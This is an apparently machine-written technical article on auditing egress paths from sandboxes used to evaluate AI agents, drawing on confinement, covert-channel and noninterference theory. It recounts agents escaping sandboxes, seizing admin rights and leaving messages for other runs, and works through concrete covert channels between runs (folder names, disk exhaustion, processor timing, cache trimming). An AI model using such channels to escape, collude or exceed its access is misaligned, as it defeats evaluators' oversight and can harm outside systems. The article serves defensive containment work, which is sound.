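# Auditing Every Outbound Channel from Sandboxes Used to Evaluate AI Agents

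## What leaves an evaluation sandbox, and the confinement problem

An evaluation sandbox is an isolated computing environment for testing an AI agent, an AI model that acts through tools such as a shell, a browser or a package installer. The isolation protects outside systems from the agent and the test from outside help. It is rarely complete, because most realistic tasks need software, web pages or other services from outside. An egress path is any component, or chain of components, through which something inside the sandbox can change something outside it. An audit tries to find every egress path and then close it, narrow it or knowingly leave it open.

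Between the 1970s and the 1990s, designers of secure military computers faced a similar problem. They had to run programs they did not trust on secret data, so they developed ways to list every path by which a secret could get out and to limit leaks through the paths they could not close. It is not obvious whether those methods also work for agent sandboxes, partly because a sandbox has so many services attached to it.

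### What an agent under test needs

The model itself usually runs outside the sandbox. In Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the evaluation program also sits outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model asks for, according to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses Inspect in its platform, Hawk. Hawk's outer program, called the runner, is trusted, makes all calls to the model and has open network access, according to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*. The sandbox is untrusted and by default can reach only a name server and the other containers of the same test.

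Even a sandbox with no network has an outbound channel, because the output of every command travels to the runner and from there to the model. AISI expects that agents may one day try to attack Inspect's own code by injection from inside the sandbox.

The research environment OpenAI ran until July 2026 illustrates the other parts. OpenAI describes it in a technical report on an incident that month, in which agents escaped the environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each training or evaluation run had its own container with a shell, Python, a browser and a package installer. OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container, with rules that varied by workload. Some workloads were supposed to have no internet or tools, while others needed limited browsing or packages.

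The most common reason an agent needs outside access is to install packages. Almost all software depends on libraries that other people wrote, and an agent that has to build or repair a program must install them. An installer would normally contact a public registry such as PyPI, the main one for Python. OpenAI's containers instead used a package mirror, an internal server that supplies software packages, often by fetching and storing copies from public registries. One of its mirrors ran Artifactory, a JFrog product. OpenAI wrote in its public account of the incident that it would grant access to Artifactory even for tasks without internet access, so that models could install certain packages. The mirror reduced direct contact with the outside and made installation more reliable. But a mirror that fetches from public registries has its own outside connection, so the sandbox's isolation depends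 on how the mirror handles requests.

Many tasks need web content too. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* mentions evaluations in which agents browse documentation, work with code repositories or use third-party tools. OpenAI gave workloads centrally controlled access to internet content through a service it called WebCache. Such a cache can serve only stored copies, or it can fetch live pages on request, and a live fetch sends out an address that the agent chose. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since rebuilt the environment and now trains its top models on a cached web.

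Before a program can contact a host by name, it must get the host's numeric address from a name server. A name server that doesn't have the address normally forwards the query to the server responsible for that domain. An agent could therefore send data out by looking up an invented name under somebody's domain, since the invented part would reach that person's server. On METR's more restrictive settings, the machine that hosts the sandbox answers lookups with placeholder addresses, and a proxy outside the sandbox makes the actual connection.

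Finally, telemetry leaves the sandbox as logs, traces, metrics and transcripts for people or programs to read. A test without telemetry produces no result. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) includes telemetry in its definition of a sandbox, which requires mechanisms for isolation, monitoring, intervention and evidence capture. Its formal model includes a boundary, monitors, a bundle of preserved evidence and a residual risk, defined as whatever crosses the boundary outward despite the controls. The evidence must also cross the boundary for anyone to read it, so a useful sandbox can't have zero output.

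### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) named the general problem. A customer gives private data to a service, which is a program someone else owns, and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. A leak is harder to notice than a wrong answer because it generally leaves no evidence. Confinement in Lampson's sense must prevent any program from leaking, even if the constraints stop the program from working.

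Lampson sorted the possible leaks into storage, legitimate and covert channels. Storage means anything that the service can write and an unconfined program can later read. An obvious example is a file in the owner's directory. Lampson also described a less obvious one, on a system that refuses to open a file already in use. A program can open a file to signal "true" and close it to signal "false", and another program can read the signal by trying to open the same file. With three such files, one for the data and two to keep sender and receiver in step, the service can transmit a stream of bits without writing anything to them. In a sandbox, the package mirror can serve as storage. Agents at OpenAI left notes for one another there, at first as files and later as directory names.

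A legitimate channel is one the service needs for its proper work. Lampson's example was the bill, since the owner must receive a copy and the service can encode data in the amounts. In a sandbox, the counterpart is a permitted web request. For hosts on its ordinary list, METR's proxy accepts only request methods meant for reading, with at most one byte of body. METR warns that the path, query and headers can still carry data out. An agent could ask a permitted package index for a package whose name spells out a password.

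Lampson defined covert channels as those "not intended for information transfer at all", such as a service's effect on the machine's load. A service can alternate between heavy and light disk use while another program measures how fast the system responds. The signal is noisy, but with suitable coding, any nonzero effect can carry information reliably. An agent could do the same by downloading large packages in bursts to slow the package mirror, while a program elsewhere in the company detects the slowdowns by timing its own downloads.

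Lampson then looked for rules that would prevent such leaks. Total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program, is sufficient but impractical, because even the operating system's handling of memory and processor time can leak. A weaker rule, transitivity, lets the program call others as long as each one is either trusted or itself confined. In OpenAI's environment, a mirror that fetches packages from the internet is not confined, so under this rule the evaluators have to trust it, including any bugs it has. After the incident, OpenAI concluded that blocking direct internet access had not been enough, because workloads could reach shared services that offered transitive paths, which are routes out through one or more intermediate services.

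For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed masking, in which the service's customer determines everything that goes into them. For instance, the customer works out the bill in advance, and the service can only accept or refuse the job. Evaluators could mask a package mirror by fixing the list of packages before the run and fetching them all, whatever the agent later requests. Masking the load on a machine is harder, since the operating system may have to slow the program down or generate pointless disk accesses. For customers who can tolerate some leakage, Lampson suggested the less demanding alternative of limiting the channel's capacity, which is the highest rate, in bits per second or per use, at which it can carry information reliably. A residual channel is one that designers know about and leave open, usually with a limit on its rate.

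All of this depends on a list of the channels. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and treated the few in the note as a sufficient list only for a plausibility argument.

### Multilevel security, storage channels and timing channels

Military computing supplied a policy for this problem. A multilevel secure system holds data at several classification levels, such as unclassified, secret and top secret, and must stop information flowing from higher levels to lower ones. In the 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the MITRE Corporation, expressed the policy as two access rules. A program may read an object only if the program's level is at least as high as the object's ("no read up"), and may write to an object only if the object's level is at least as high as the program's ("no write down"). The ban on writing down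 stops a Trojan horse, a malicious program that a cleared user runs in good faith, from copying a secret file into an unclassified one. Gligor (1993) points out in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* that ordinary file permissions can't prevent this, because the system cannot determine whether a program acting for a user is releasing that user's data legitimately. Two levels can also be incomparable, like two separate projects of equal secrecy, in which case neither may send information to the other.

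The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. Most real systems need a way to release information, such as a report from which an officer has removed the secrets. A downgrader is a trusted component with permission to pass selected information across a boundary.

Bell and LaPadula's rules govern files, messages and other things that a system treats as containers of data. Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) calls channels through such containers overt. It calls channels covert if they use things not normally regarded as containers, such as file locks, "device busy" flags and the passing of time. As Kemmerer noted, this is broader than Lampson's usage because it includes the file-lock trick, which Lampson had classed as a storage channel. The broader sense became standard, and a covert channel now means a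 path that carries information against the policy by means not intended for communication.

Covert channels are either storage channels or timing channels. In a storage channel, the sender changes a stored value that the receiver can observe. In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes for the receiver, who needs a clock to notice. For both kinds, Kemmerer required that the sender and receiver have access to the same attribute of a shared resource, and that they have a way to start the exchange and keep it in order.

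A package mirror can provide both. If the mirror keeps a copy of every package that anyone requests, the agent can request an obscure package to send a 1 and make no request to send a 0. A person outside the sandbox who can list the mirror's contents reads the bit from storage. Someone who can only request packages may be able to read it from the delay, since a stored copy arrives sooner than one the mirror has to fetch. That request also stores the package, so each package name can carry only one bit to this reader.

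### From levels to sandboxes

The agent's compartment corresponds to the high level, and the outside world to the low level. The rest of the vocabulary carries over fairly well.

| Multilevel system | Evaluation sandbox |
|---|---|
| High level | The sandbox and everything the agent has read there |
| Low level | Everything outside, from public registries to the company's other machines |
| Trojan horse | The agent |
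| Receiver | A web server, a person, or an agent in another run |
| Trusted computing base | The runner, the container or virtual machine, the network rules, the proxies and the mirror |
| Downgrader | The proxy that passes approved requests, and the logging system that exports transcripts |

An evaluation sandbox can reveal sensitive information about the organization that runs it. AISI tested this by placing OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in one of its sandboxes and prompting the agent to find out where it was. The sandbox had no outside access except proxies to language models. AISI reports that the agent identified the institute from domain names in network settings and certificates, and inferred an employee's full name from a username in the name-lookup settings. A single request to an internal service returned over a thousand names of fine-tuned models, from which the agent reconstructed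 a timeline of the institute's research. Much of this information came from the infrastructure that connects a sandbox to the services it needs.

Multilevel security is still an imperfect match. One difference is that Lampson's customer feared leaks, while evaluators also fear actions, such as deleting a file, making a purchase or breaking into another company's systems. OpenAI names three risks as the reason for its controls: uncontrolled outbound activity, forbidden destinations and poor visibility of what a model did on the network. Limiting capacity does much less against actions than against leaks. At one bit per second, a one-megabyte file takes about three months to get out, while a hundred-byte command takes less than fourteen minutes. A rule that permits only reading doesn't fully solve the problem either because, as METR notes of its own proxy, the proxy does not control what a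 host does when it receives a read request.

Evaluators also care about what enters the sandbox. Bell and LaPadula's rules let information flow upward freely, but a test of whether a model can exploit a software flaw is spoiled if the agent downloads the solution. Messages between runs do similar damage. Covert channel analysis can handle this, and Gligor discusses a case with the direction reversed, in which a Trojan horse in a payments program receives instructions from a less trusted user and prints improper cheques. The analysis takes more work, however, because a sandbox policy is closer to a separation policy, which forbids flow in both directions, with every run incomparable to every other. Gligor observes that paths authorised by a multilevel policy can be covert channels under a separation policy. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, reports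 that the company's red-teaming agents found communication across isolated tasks, as well as new paths to the internet.

Kemmerer assumed collusion between a sender with access to the data and a receiver without it, and the typical sender was a Trojan horse written beforehand. A capable agent, however, can search for a channel during the run, with no prior plan and no partner. In one training task that OpenAI describes, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the interface had no function for that. The agent explored its surroundings, discovered that its browser ran with full administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time. In July 2026 OpenAI described another model that was supposed to post its results only to the chat service Slack. The benchmark's instructions called for a submission on the public code-hosting site GitHub,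 so the model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox and submitted the results to GitHub. Earlier, less persistent models had not managed this.

Lampson already required confinement to hold for arbitrary programs, so a clever sender doesn't change the problem in principle. The difficulty is with the trusted computing base, because methods such as Kemmerer's shared resource matrix, a table of which operations can read or modify each shared attribute, start from a description of what the components do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had reached the internet through flaws in the Artifactory mirror that nobody at OpenAI or JFrog knew about. An auditor working from a description of the mirror's intended operations would not have listed those flaws.

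## What a proof about information flow guarantees

A proof about information flow starts from a description of the whole system and shows that nothing one party does can change what another party observes, by any path the description includes. It doesn't rely on a list of egress paths, from which an auditor can omit one. For a sandbox, the hard parts are describing the system correctly and deciding how to handle the flows that evaluators want.

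### Denning's lattice

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) set out a structure for such proofs. The model has storage objects (files, or even single program variables), processes that move information between them, and a finite set of security classes. A → B means that information of class A may flow into class B. A value computed from inputs of classes A and B has class A ⊕ B. The system is secure if no sequence of operations can cause a flow that the arrows do not permit.

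Denning argued from consistency that the classes must form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a lowest class above both and a highest class below both. If a program may copy *a* into *b* and then *b* into *c*, a ban on copying *a* straight into *c* achieves nothing, so A → B and B → C must imply A → C. If the classes are combinations of the marks "medical", "financial" and "criminal", for example, a summary that draws on a medical record and a financial one may go only into a file with at least those two marks. Because permitted flows are transitive, a sequence of operations is secure if each operation is.

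Denning also described implicit flows, which are easy to overlook. Take the statement "if *a* = 0 then *b* := 0", and let *b* start at 1. Anyone who finds *b* still at 1 afterwards knows that *a* was not 0, although the program never wrote to *b*. A monitor that only watches data being copied will miss this flow. An agent could also convey information this way, by *not* making a request.

Using the lattice for a sandbox raises two difficulties. First, Denning excluded covert channels in Lampson's sense, such as a program's effect on the machine's load. Second, the lattice can't express a rule that the agent may send to public registries only through the package mirror. If the agent may send to the mirror and the mirror may send to the registries, transitivity forces the policy to let the agent send to the registries directly.

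### Noninterference on a small machine

Denning's model tracks information from object to object. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, started instead from what each user can see. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. A security policy is then a set of noninterference assertions.

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives the definition in a convenient notation. A machine starts in state s₀. Each action *x* returns an output and moves the machine to a new state, and run(s₀, α) is the state after a sequence of actions α. Each action belongs to a domain, dom(*x*), which can be a user or a compartment. The policy is a relation, u ⇝ v, meaning that domain u may interfere with domain v. Every domain may interfere with itself. The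 purge function deletes from a history every action by a domain that may not interfere with v:

```
purge(⟨⟩, v)    =  ⟨⟩
purge(x·α, v)   =  x·purge(α, v)    if dom(x) ⇝ v
                =  purge(α, v)      otherwise
```

The machine is secure if, for every history α and every action *x*,

```
output(run(s₀, α), x)  =  output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(x))), x)
```

In other words, whoever performs *x* gets the same answer whether or not the forbidden actions ever happened.

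A machine has two users, the Agent and an Outsider, and a policy that the Agent may not interfere with the Outsider. Each user's only action is to take a numbered ticket, and the output is the number. The Outsider takes a ticket, the Agent takes two, and then the Outsider takes another. One version of the machine has a separate roll of tickets for each user, while the other has a single shared roll.

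| Step | Separate rolls | Shared roll |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider takes a ticket | 1 | 1 |
| Agent takes a ticket | 1 | 2 |
| Agent takes a ticket | 2 | 3 |
| Outsider takes a ticket | 2 | 4 |
| Outsider's last ticket if the Agent's steps are purged | 2 | 2 |

With separate rolls, the Outsider's last ticket is number 2 in both the full history and the purged one. With a shared roll, it is number 4 in the full history and number 2 in the purged one, so the machine is insecure. The Agent can send the Outsider any number by taking that many tickets between two of the Outsider's. A service that gives consecutive job numbers to users on both sides of a boundary has the same flaw.

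Proving a machine secure means covering every possible history, although a single history can show that it is insecure. Goguen and Meseguer's unwinding theorem, which Rushby restates, reduces the proof to checks on single steps. For each domain, the prover chooses which part of the state that domain can see. The domain's outputs must depend only on that view, and actions by domains that may not interfere with it must leave the view unchanged. If two states look alike to a domain, they must still look alike to it after the same action in both. Security for histories of any length then follows by induction.

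For the separate rolls, each user's view is their own roll, and every check passes trivially. For the shared roll, the Outsider's view must include the roll because the Outsider's ticket numbers depend on it. The Agent's action changes the roll, so a check fails, and that failure shows where the channel is. Analysts can use failed checks on real designs in the same way. *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (UC Davis, 2026) gives the example of object creation on the Secure Ada Target.

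### A live mirror fails by design

Suppose a package mirror sits between the agent and a public registry, and fetches any package it doesn't already have. When the agent asks for such a package, the registry's operator sees a request. If the agent's actions are purged from the history, the operator sees no request, so the system does not satisfy noninterference. Fixing bugs in the mirror wouldn't help, because the agent's request is supposed to cause the fetch. Transcripts violate noninterference for the same reason.

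A policy with Agent ⇝ Mirror and Mirror ⇝ Registry but without Agent ⇝ Registry doesn't fix the problem. Rushby showed that, under the definition above, this policy would still forbid the agent to have any influence on the registry, even through the mirror. The only satisfactory interpretation Rushby found was that the mirror has two isolated parts, one that receives information from the agent and another that sends information to the registry.

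Lampson's masking could be applied to packages by splitting the mirror in two. One half downloads a fixed list of packages and passes them to the other, which serves the agent and never sends anything back to the first. This can satisfy plain noninterference, but the evaluators must know in advance which packages a task could need.

### Permitting flow only through the mirror

Designers of encryption equipment had the same problem. In Rushby's example, messages enter a device in plain text and leave it encrypted, but their headers must bypass the encryption so that the network can route the messages. The plain-text side must influence the network side, and the designers want to be sure it does so only through the encryption unit or the header bypass. Rushby calls such policies intransitive, because permission to go from A to B and from B to C doesn't include permission to go from A to C directly.

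J. Thomas Haigh and William Young had published a suitable definition in the 1980s, and Rushby adopted it. The change is to purge fewer actions. An agent's action stays in the history if a permitted intermediary acted afterwards and could have passed its effect along. A function called sources works backwards through the history to find the domains that may have influenced an observer u:

```
sources(⟨⟩, u)   =  {u}
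sources(x·α, u)  =  sources(α, u) ∪ {dom(x)}   if dom(x) ⇝ v for some v in sources(α, u)
                 =  sources(α, u)              otherwise
```

The new purge, ipurge, keeps an action *x* only if dom(*x*) is among the sources of the sequence that begins with *x*. The security condition is otherwise the same.

Suppose the agent requests package *p*, the mirror fetches it, and the agent then requests package *q*. Working backward, we remove the request for *q* because the agent may not influence the registry directly and the mirror does nothing afterwards. We keep the fetch because Mirror ⇝ Registry, and the request for *p* because Agent ⇝ Mirror and the mirror acted later. So the registry's operator may learn about *p* but must not be able to tell whether the agent asked for *q*. A direct network connection from the agent to the registry would violate this condition, as would a shared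 roll of tickets.

For a system made of stored values, Rushby also proved a rule that is easier to check, assuming the access controls work as described. If one domain can change a location that another can observe, the policy must allow the first to interfere with the second. The agent may therefore write where the mirror reads, but nowhere that the registry reads. In the early 1980s, Rushby had proposed a kind of shortcut that here would mean taking the mirror out of the design and proving that everything left is isolated. He reports that later work found a subtle flaw in his method.

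Intransitive noninterference doesn't limit what the mirror may pass on. Once the mirror acts, everything the agent did beforehand stays in the purged history, so the definition permits all of it to reach the registry. A mirror that attached the agent's full command history to every fetch would still satisfy the definition. Rushby says in a footnote that specifying what such components must do is "a separate problem". Covert channel analysis, as Gligor describes it, doesn't address this problem either, because it looks for communication that the policy forbids, and this policy lets the agent communicate with the mirror and the mirror with the registry.

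Goguen and Meseguer had objected to trusted processes for a related reason. They thought letting a subsystem perform arbitrary actions was unnecessarily dangerous, and wanted designers to state precise policies for how it interacts with the rest of the system. For a mirror, such a policy might require every outgoing request to be for a package on an approved list, in a fixed format with no field the agent can fill. The proof would have to cover any bytes the agent sends, including malformed requests designed to take over the mirror. Even then, a choice among 1,000 approved packages carries almost ten bits, and the timing of the fetches could carry more. Noninterference doesn't measure the capacity of these remaining channels.

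In the OpenAI incident, an intransitive policy with a live mirror would have allowed the agents' route through the mirror. A proof that nothing could bypass the mirror might therefore have been correct and still not have prevented the escape.

### Where a correct proof can mislead

Sandboxes have many components, so it would be convenient to prove each one secure separately. The computer scientist Daryl McCullough showed in the late 1980s that components proven secure this way can be insecure together when they behave unpredictably. In a well-known example, a component receives secret messages and sends others at unpredictable times. On a signal, it publicly announces whether the total number of secret messages it has sent and received is odd or even. The announcement reveals nothing about the messages it received, because it could always have sent one more.

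Two such components can be connected so that each one's secret messages go to the other, while a user sends secret messages to one of them. Each message between the components adds one to both totals, so the two announcements match if the user has sent an even number of messages and differ if the number is odd. The connected system therefore leaks one bit, even though each component is secure alone. McCullough proposed a stronger property, restrictiveness, which still holds when components that have it are connected. Evaluators with separate proofs for a container, a proxy and a mirror would need those proofs to establish a property like restrictiveness, or they would need a proof about the whole sandbox.

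A second problem is that a proof about the design may not hold for the code. It is much easier to prove properties of a short specification and then show that the program *refines* it, meaning that the program does only what the specification allows. But a program can refine a leak-free specification and still leak secrets. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, give the example of a random-number generator specified only to return some integer. A program that returns the value of a secret variable meets that specification. *Granite* (2026), which is about verifying processors, makes the same point about proofs of functional correctness.

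A mirror's specification could easily have this gap. Suppose it allows the mirror to download from any of four approved servers. A program that picks the server according to two bits of the agent's data is a valid refinement, and each download reveals those bits to the servers' operators. One solution is to remove every visible choice from the specification, which takes a lot of work.

A proof covers only what its model includes. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that their output function captured all the information the system gives to users, and they did not try to describe what users might learn in other ways. Rushby gives an example from Bell and LaPadula's own application of their model to Multics, an early operating system. Two operations in that application are known to permit insecure flows because the model didn't treat access-control tables as objects that could carry information. A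 proof about a sandbox would have the same gap if its model left out a log collector or a shared name server.

### The seL4 proof

seL4 shows how far such a proof can go on real code. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that manages memory, processor time and communication and leaves everything else to ordinary programs. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, reported in 2013 a machine-checked proof that its 8,830 lines of C enforce a variant of intransitive noninterference. They assumed that all the programs running on the kernel after start-up are malicious, work together and know the system's full configuration. If someone sets up partitions correctly, a program in one partition cannot learn the contents of another except through channels that the policy allows. A partition can hold an entire Linux system, so in principle it could hold an agent's sandbox.

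The proof covers a variant called nonleakage, which protects the contents of partitions but does not hide from each partition how many steps the others have taken. This exception barely weakens the guarantee here because the kernel runs the partitions on a fixed schedule, which everyone is allowed to know.

The work revealed channels that surprised even people who had spent years on seL4, including one that involved deletion. A program on seL4 refers to an object through a capability, an unforgeable reference with access rights, and the kernel deletes the object when its last capability disappears. By deleting its own capability, a program could find out whether another partition still held one. The team prevented this by storing a spare copy of every boundary-crossing capability where no partition can reach it, so the last one never disappears. They also had to disable all interrupts except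 the timer, because the kernel doesn't isolate one partition's interrupts from another's.

Murray and colleagues dealt with the refinement problem by making the specification more deterministic until none of its open choices was visible to programs. This took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months, and the flow proof took about 26. Both depended on an earlier proof of functional correctness that took some 25 person-years. A comparable proof for a package mirror, which has to handle web requests, archives and a database, would probably take much more work unless someone wrote a very small mirror for the purpose.

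The proof's assumptions would also restrict a sandbox. The proof assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and 450 lines of assembly code are correct. It also requires that devices have no direct access to memory and that partitions can't communicate through external devices. A network card connected to a shared mirror is an external device, so the security of that route depends on the mirror and the network. Murray and colleagues point out that someone could port the kernel to a processor with extra registers that the kernel neither reads nor clears. One partition could then leave data in those registers for the next, even though the proof would still be formally valid.

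### Adding time to the proof

The proof's largest gap is timing. Murray and colleagues list shared caches and devices as timing channels that certainly exist in seL4, and a partition can also overrun its turn by making a system call just before the turn ends. The proof covers none of these because, as *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains, the seL4 verification had no concept of time.

A processor cache, which stores recently used data for fast access, can serve as such a channel. The receiver fills the cache with its own data and waits for the sender to run. It then reads its data back and times each access. Slow accesses show where the sender has displaced the data, so the sender can encode a message by choosing which parts to displace.

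*Time Protection* (2018) proposed that operating systems should prevent this the way they already protect memory, and tested a version of seL4 that did so. When the processor switches between domains, the kernel clears the hardware state inside the core. It divides the larger caches so that domains never share any part of them. Clearing can take longer when there is more state, so the kernel also waits until the worst-case time has passed before starting the next domain. Buckley and colleagues report that ordinary x86 and Arm processors had some state that no instruction could reset. Other researchers then added such an instruction to an open-source processor, which increased its silicon area by 0.4%.

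Proving that time protection works is difficult, partly because chip designers deliberately leave the order of memory accesses unspecified. Buckley and colleagues replaced the exact sequence with the set of all addresses that a domain might touch, and reasoned about every possible sequence within that set. They proved that time protection holds if a secure model of the system tracks those addresses and the kernel and hardware meet stated requirements. As of 2023, they had not connected this result to seL4's existing proofs. They also assumed a single core and complete isolation between domains, so the result does not cover a sandbox that communicates with a mirror.

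The programme of the seL4 Summit (2026), held in September, describes the verification of time protection as ongoing, though a new approach has removed the main cause of damage to the older proofs. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the project, says it has also built ways for domains to send one-way messages with no timing channel in the reverse direction. A sandbox could use these to receive packages without sending replies. None of this would cover delays in a mirror on another machine.

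### Labels on what an agent reads

Manuel Costa, Boris Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft applied information-flow control directly to AI agents in a system called FIDES, which they presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). FIDES is a planner, the program that passes messages between a model and its tools. It is mainly meant to stop prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads, such as an email, contains an attacker's instructions.

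FIDES labels data with how confidential it is and whether it comes from a trusted source. As the model reads more, FIDES raises the label on the model's context to cover everything in it, much as Denning's ⊕ combines classes. Before a consequential tool call, the planner checks the label against a fixed policy. For instance, it could refuse to email a private document to someone who isn't allowed to read it. To avoid raising the label too often, FIDES can keep a tool's result in a variable, which the model can pass to another tool without reading it.

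The check doesn't depend on the model's intentions. The label covers everything in the model's context, whatever the model says about its data, so FIDES can block a hostile agent's calls to the tools that the planner controls. But FIDES tracks labelled data and doesn't limit what the agent can encode in a call that the policy permits. In an evaluation sandbox, everything the agent has read is on the same side of the boundary, so the check can only allow or block all use of the package mirror. An agent that is allowed to use the mirror still chooses which packages to request, in what order and when.

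A shell is harder still, because one labelled tool call can start a program that takes thousands of actions. If that program exploits a flaw in the mirror, only the shell command that started it is visible to the planner.

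## Listing channels from a design: the shared resource matrix applied to a sandbox

A proof about a whole sandbox needs a formal model of every service in it, but most evaluators have only design documents and manuals. With Kemmerer's shared resource matrix, an auditor can fill in a table by hand from those English descriptions and redo it later from a formal specification or source code. The table gives a list of places where a channel could exist. Kemmerer said the method increases confidence in the list but does not guarantee that it is complete.

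### The method step by step

Each row of the table is an attribute of a shared resource, meaning a property that more than one process can read or change. Kemmerer listed attributes instead of whole resources because two processes may see different attributes of the same resource. For example, one may learn only whether a file is locked, while another learns its size. The columns are the operations the system offers, such as reading, writing or locking a file.

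For each operation and attribute, the auditor decides whether the operation can reference the attribute (R), modify it (M), both or neither. In an English description, words such as "if" and "checks" usually indicate an R, and words such as "set" and "replace" an M. In source code, an operation modifies whatever is on the left of an assignment. It references whatever is on the right and any value that decides which branch runs, so the matrix includes Denning's implicit flows.

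An operation gets an R only if its caller can learn something from it. Young's lecture slides, *Detecting Covert Channels*, give the example of a "create" command that makes a file if the name is free and otherwise does nothing. The file exists afterwards whether or not it existed before, so the caller learns nothing and the command gets no R for the file's existence. If the command returned an error for a taken name, it would get an R.

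The auditor then adds indirect reads, a step called taking the transitive closure. In Kemmerer's example, a login operation references the password file and modifies a list of active users, which a second operation references. The second operation also gets an R for the password file, because someone reading the list could learn about the passwords if the list depends on them. In general, if operation P references an attribute that operation Q modifies, P gets an R for everything Q references. The auditor, or a short program, repeats this until no new marks appear.

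A row can hold a channel only if it has both an R and an M. Under Kemmerer's criteria, every channel needs a shared attribute and some way to start the exchange and keep it in order. For a storage channel, the sender must also be able to change the attribute, and the receiver must be able to detect the change. For a timing channel, both parties need a time reference such as a clock, and the sender must be able to vary how long the receiver takes to detect a change. The auditor can dismiss a candidate if the two processes are allowed to communicate anyway, if the receiver learns nothing useful, or if the sender and receiver are the same process; all other candidates are potential channels.

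Kemmerer noted that finding a way to start and order the exchange takes imagination and insight into the system, so an auditor who can't think of one might dismiss a real channel. With capable agents, it is safer to assume that a way exists, because an agent can look for one during the run and two copies of the same model may independently arrive at the same convention.

### A small sandbox and its matrix

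Consider a hypothetical sandbox in which two runs, A and B, test agents in separate containers on one physical host. The runs share five things:

- **The package mirror** holds a fixed list of approved packages. A run can also save packages that it has built, each in a new folder. Only the run that saved a build can open it, but every run can list the folder names. Staff use the mirror's connection to a public registry once a week to update the approved packages.
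- **The web cache** holds copies of web pages that staff collected before the test. It records which pages the runs fetch, and each night it deletes the pages that nobody fetched that day.
- **The name resolver** gives runs the addresses of internal services and refuses all other names. For the log collector, it forwards unknown names to outside name servers.
- **The log collector** receives every command and its output, along with a record of each request to the mirror or the cache. It looks up each host name that appears in the logs and adds the numeric address, which makes the logs easier to search.
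- **The host** divides its processor time between the two containers.

Parts of this design are common. Willison (2026) found in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT "container" environment* that ChatGPT's container blocked general outbound access from user code but let package managers fetch packages through internal registry proxies.

The policy is that transcripts go to staff and nothing else leaves a run, either to the outside or to another run. OpenAI similarly intends agents to remain isolated from one another in most of its training and evaluation settings. The design seems to satisfy the policy because a run has no operation that contacts an outside server.

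The matrix has seven operations.

| Operation | Performed by | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Install | A run | Lists the mirror's folders and downloads a package |
| Save | A run | Puts a build in a new folder, or fails if the name is taken or the disk is full |
| Browse | A run | Gets a page from the cache, or an error if the page is missing |
| Execute | A run | Runs a command in the container |
| Trim | The web cache | Deletes the pages that nobody fetched that day |
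| Label | The log collector | Looks up the host names in the logs |
| Answer | An outside name server | Receives a lookup and replies |

The matrix below omits the weekly update because no run can request it or choose what it downloads. R and M come directly from the description, and a lower-case r marks an indirect read that only the closure adds.

| Attribute | Install | Save | Browse | Execute | Trim | Label | Answer |
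|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored files on the mirror | R | M | | | | r | r |
| Directory names on the mirror | R | R, M | | | | r | r |
| Free space on the mirror | r | R, M | | | | r | r |
| Stored pages in the cache | | | R | | R, M | r | r |
| Cache's record of past fetches | | | r, M | | R, M | r | r |
| Queried names | | | | | | M | R |
| Log fields | M | M | M | M | | R, M | r |
| Processor load | | | | R, M | | r | r |

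Three channels between the runs are visible without the closure, and the simplest uses directory names. An agent in run A names a folder after its message, and an agent in run B lists the folders. The University of Texas at Austin's *Covert Channels* describes a textbook version in which the sender creates a file called 0bit or 1bit in a directory that the receiver can list but whose files it can't read. The agents at OpenAI that left messages in directory names used the same kind of attribute.

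Free space is another storage channel. Run A either fills the disk or leaves room, and run B tries to save something and sees whether it succeeds. Gligor calls this a resource-exhaustion channel. A short English description can easily miss it, since such descriptions often don't mention that a disk or table can fill up. Kemmerer expected more channels of this type to appear at the implementation stage, where resources are finite.

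Processor load is a timing channel. Lecture notes from UC Davis describe one between two virtual machines that share a processor. The sender gives up the processor at once to send a 0 and uses its full turn to send a 1. The receiver measures how soon its own turn comes. This row also represents several others. The design in *Airlock* (2026) confines untrusted agents to virtual machines and removes most of the memory they would share with the host, but its threat model still lists performance counters, competition for shared resources and channels inside the processor as possible covert channels.

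Other marks are false alarms. Stored files have both an R and an M, but no agent can change an approved package, and only the run that saved a build can open it, so the build's sender and receiver are the same run. The r for free space under Install is also harmless, because a folder in the listing shows only that the mirror had room when someone saved it, and an agent that can create folders has easier ways to send a message.

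### Two channels that need the closure

No run can directly read the cache's record of past fetches, so the direct marks in the record's row show no channel from one run to another. But Trim references the record to select which stored pages to delete, and Browse shows a run whether a page is still stored. The closure therefore adds an r for the record under Browse.

To use this channel, the agents need the same list of obscure pages in the same order. An agent in run A fetches a page to send a 1 and skips it to send a 0. That night, Trim deletes the skipped pages. The next day, an agent in run B requests all the pages and reads a 1 from each page it gets and a 0 from each error. The nightly deletion synchronizes the two agents. The pages need to be obscure because another run that fetched one of the skipped pages would turn a 0 into a 1.

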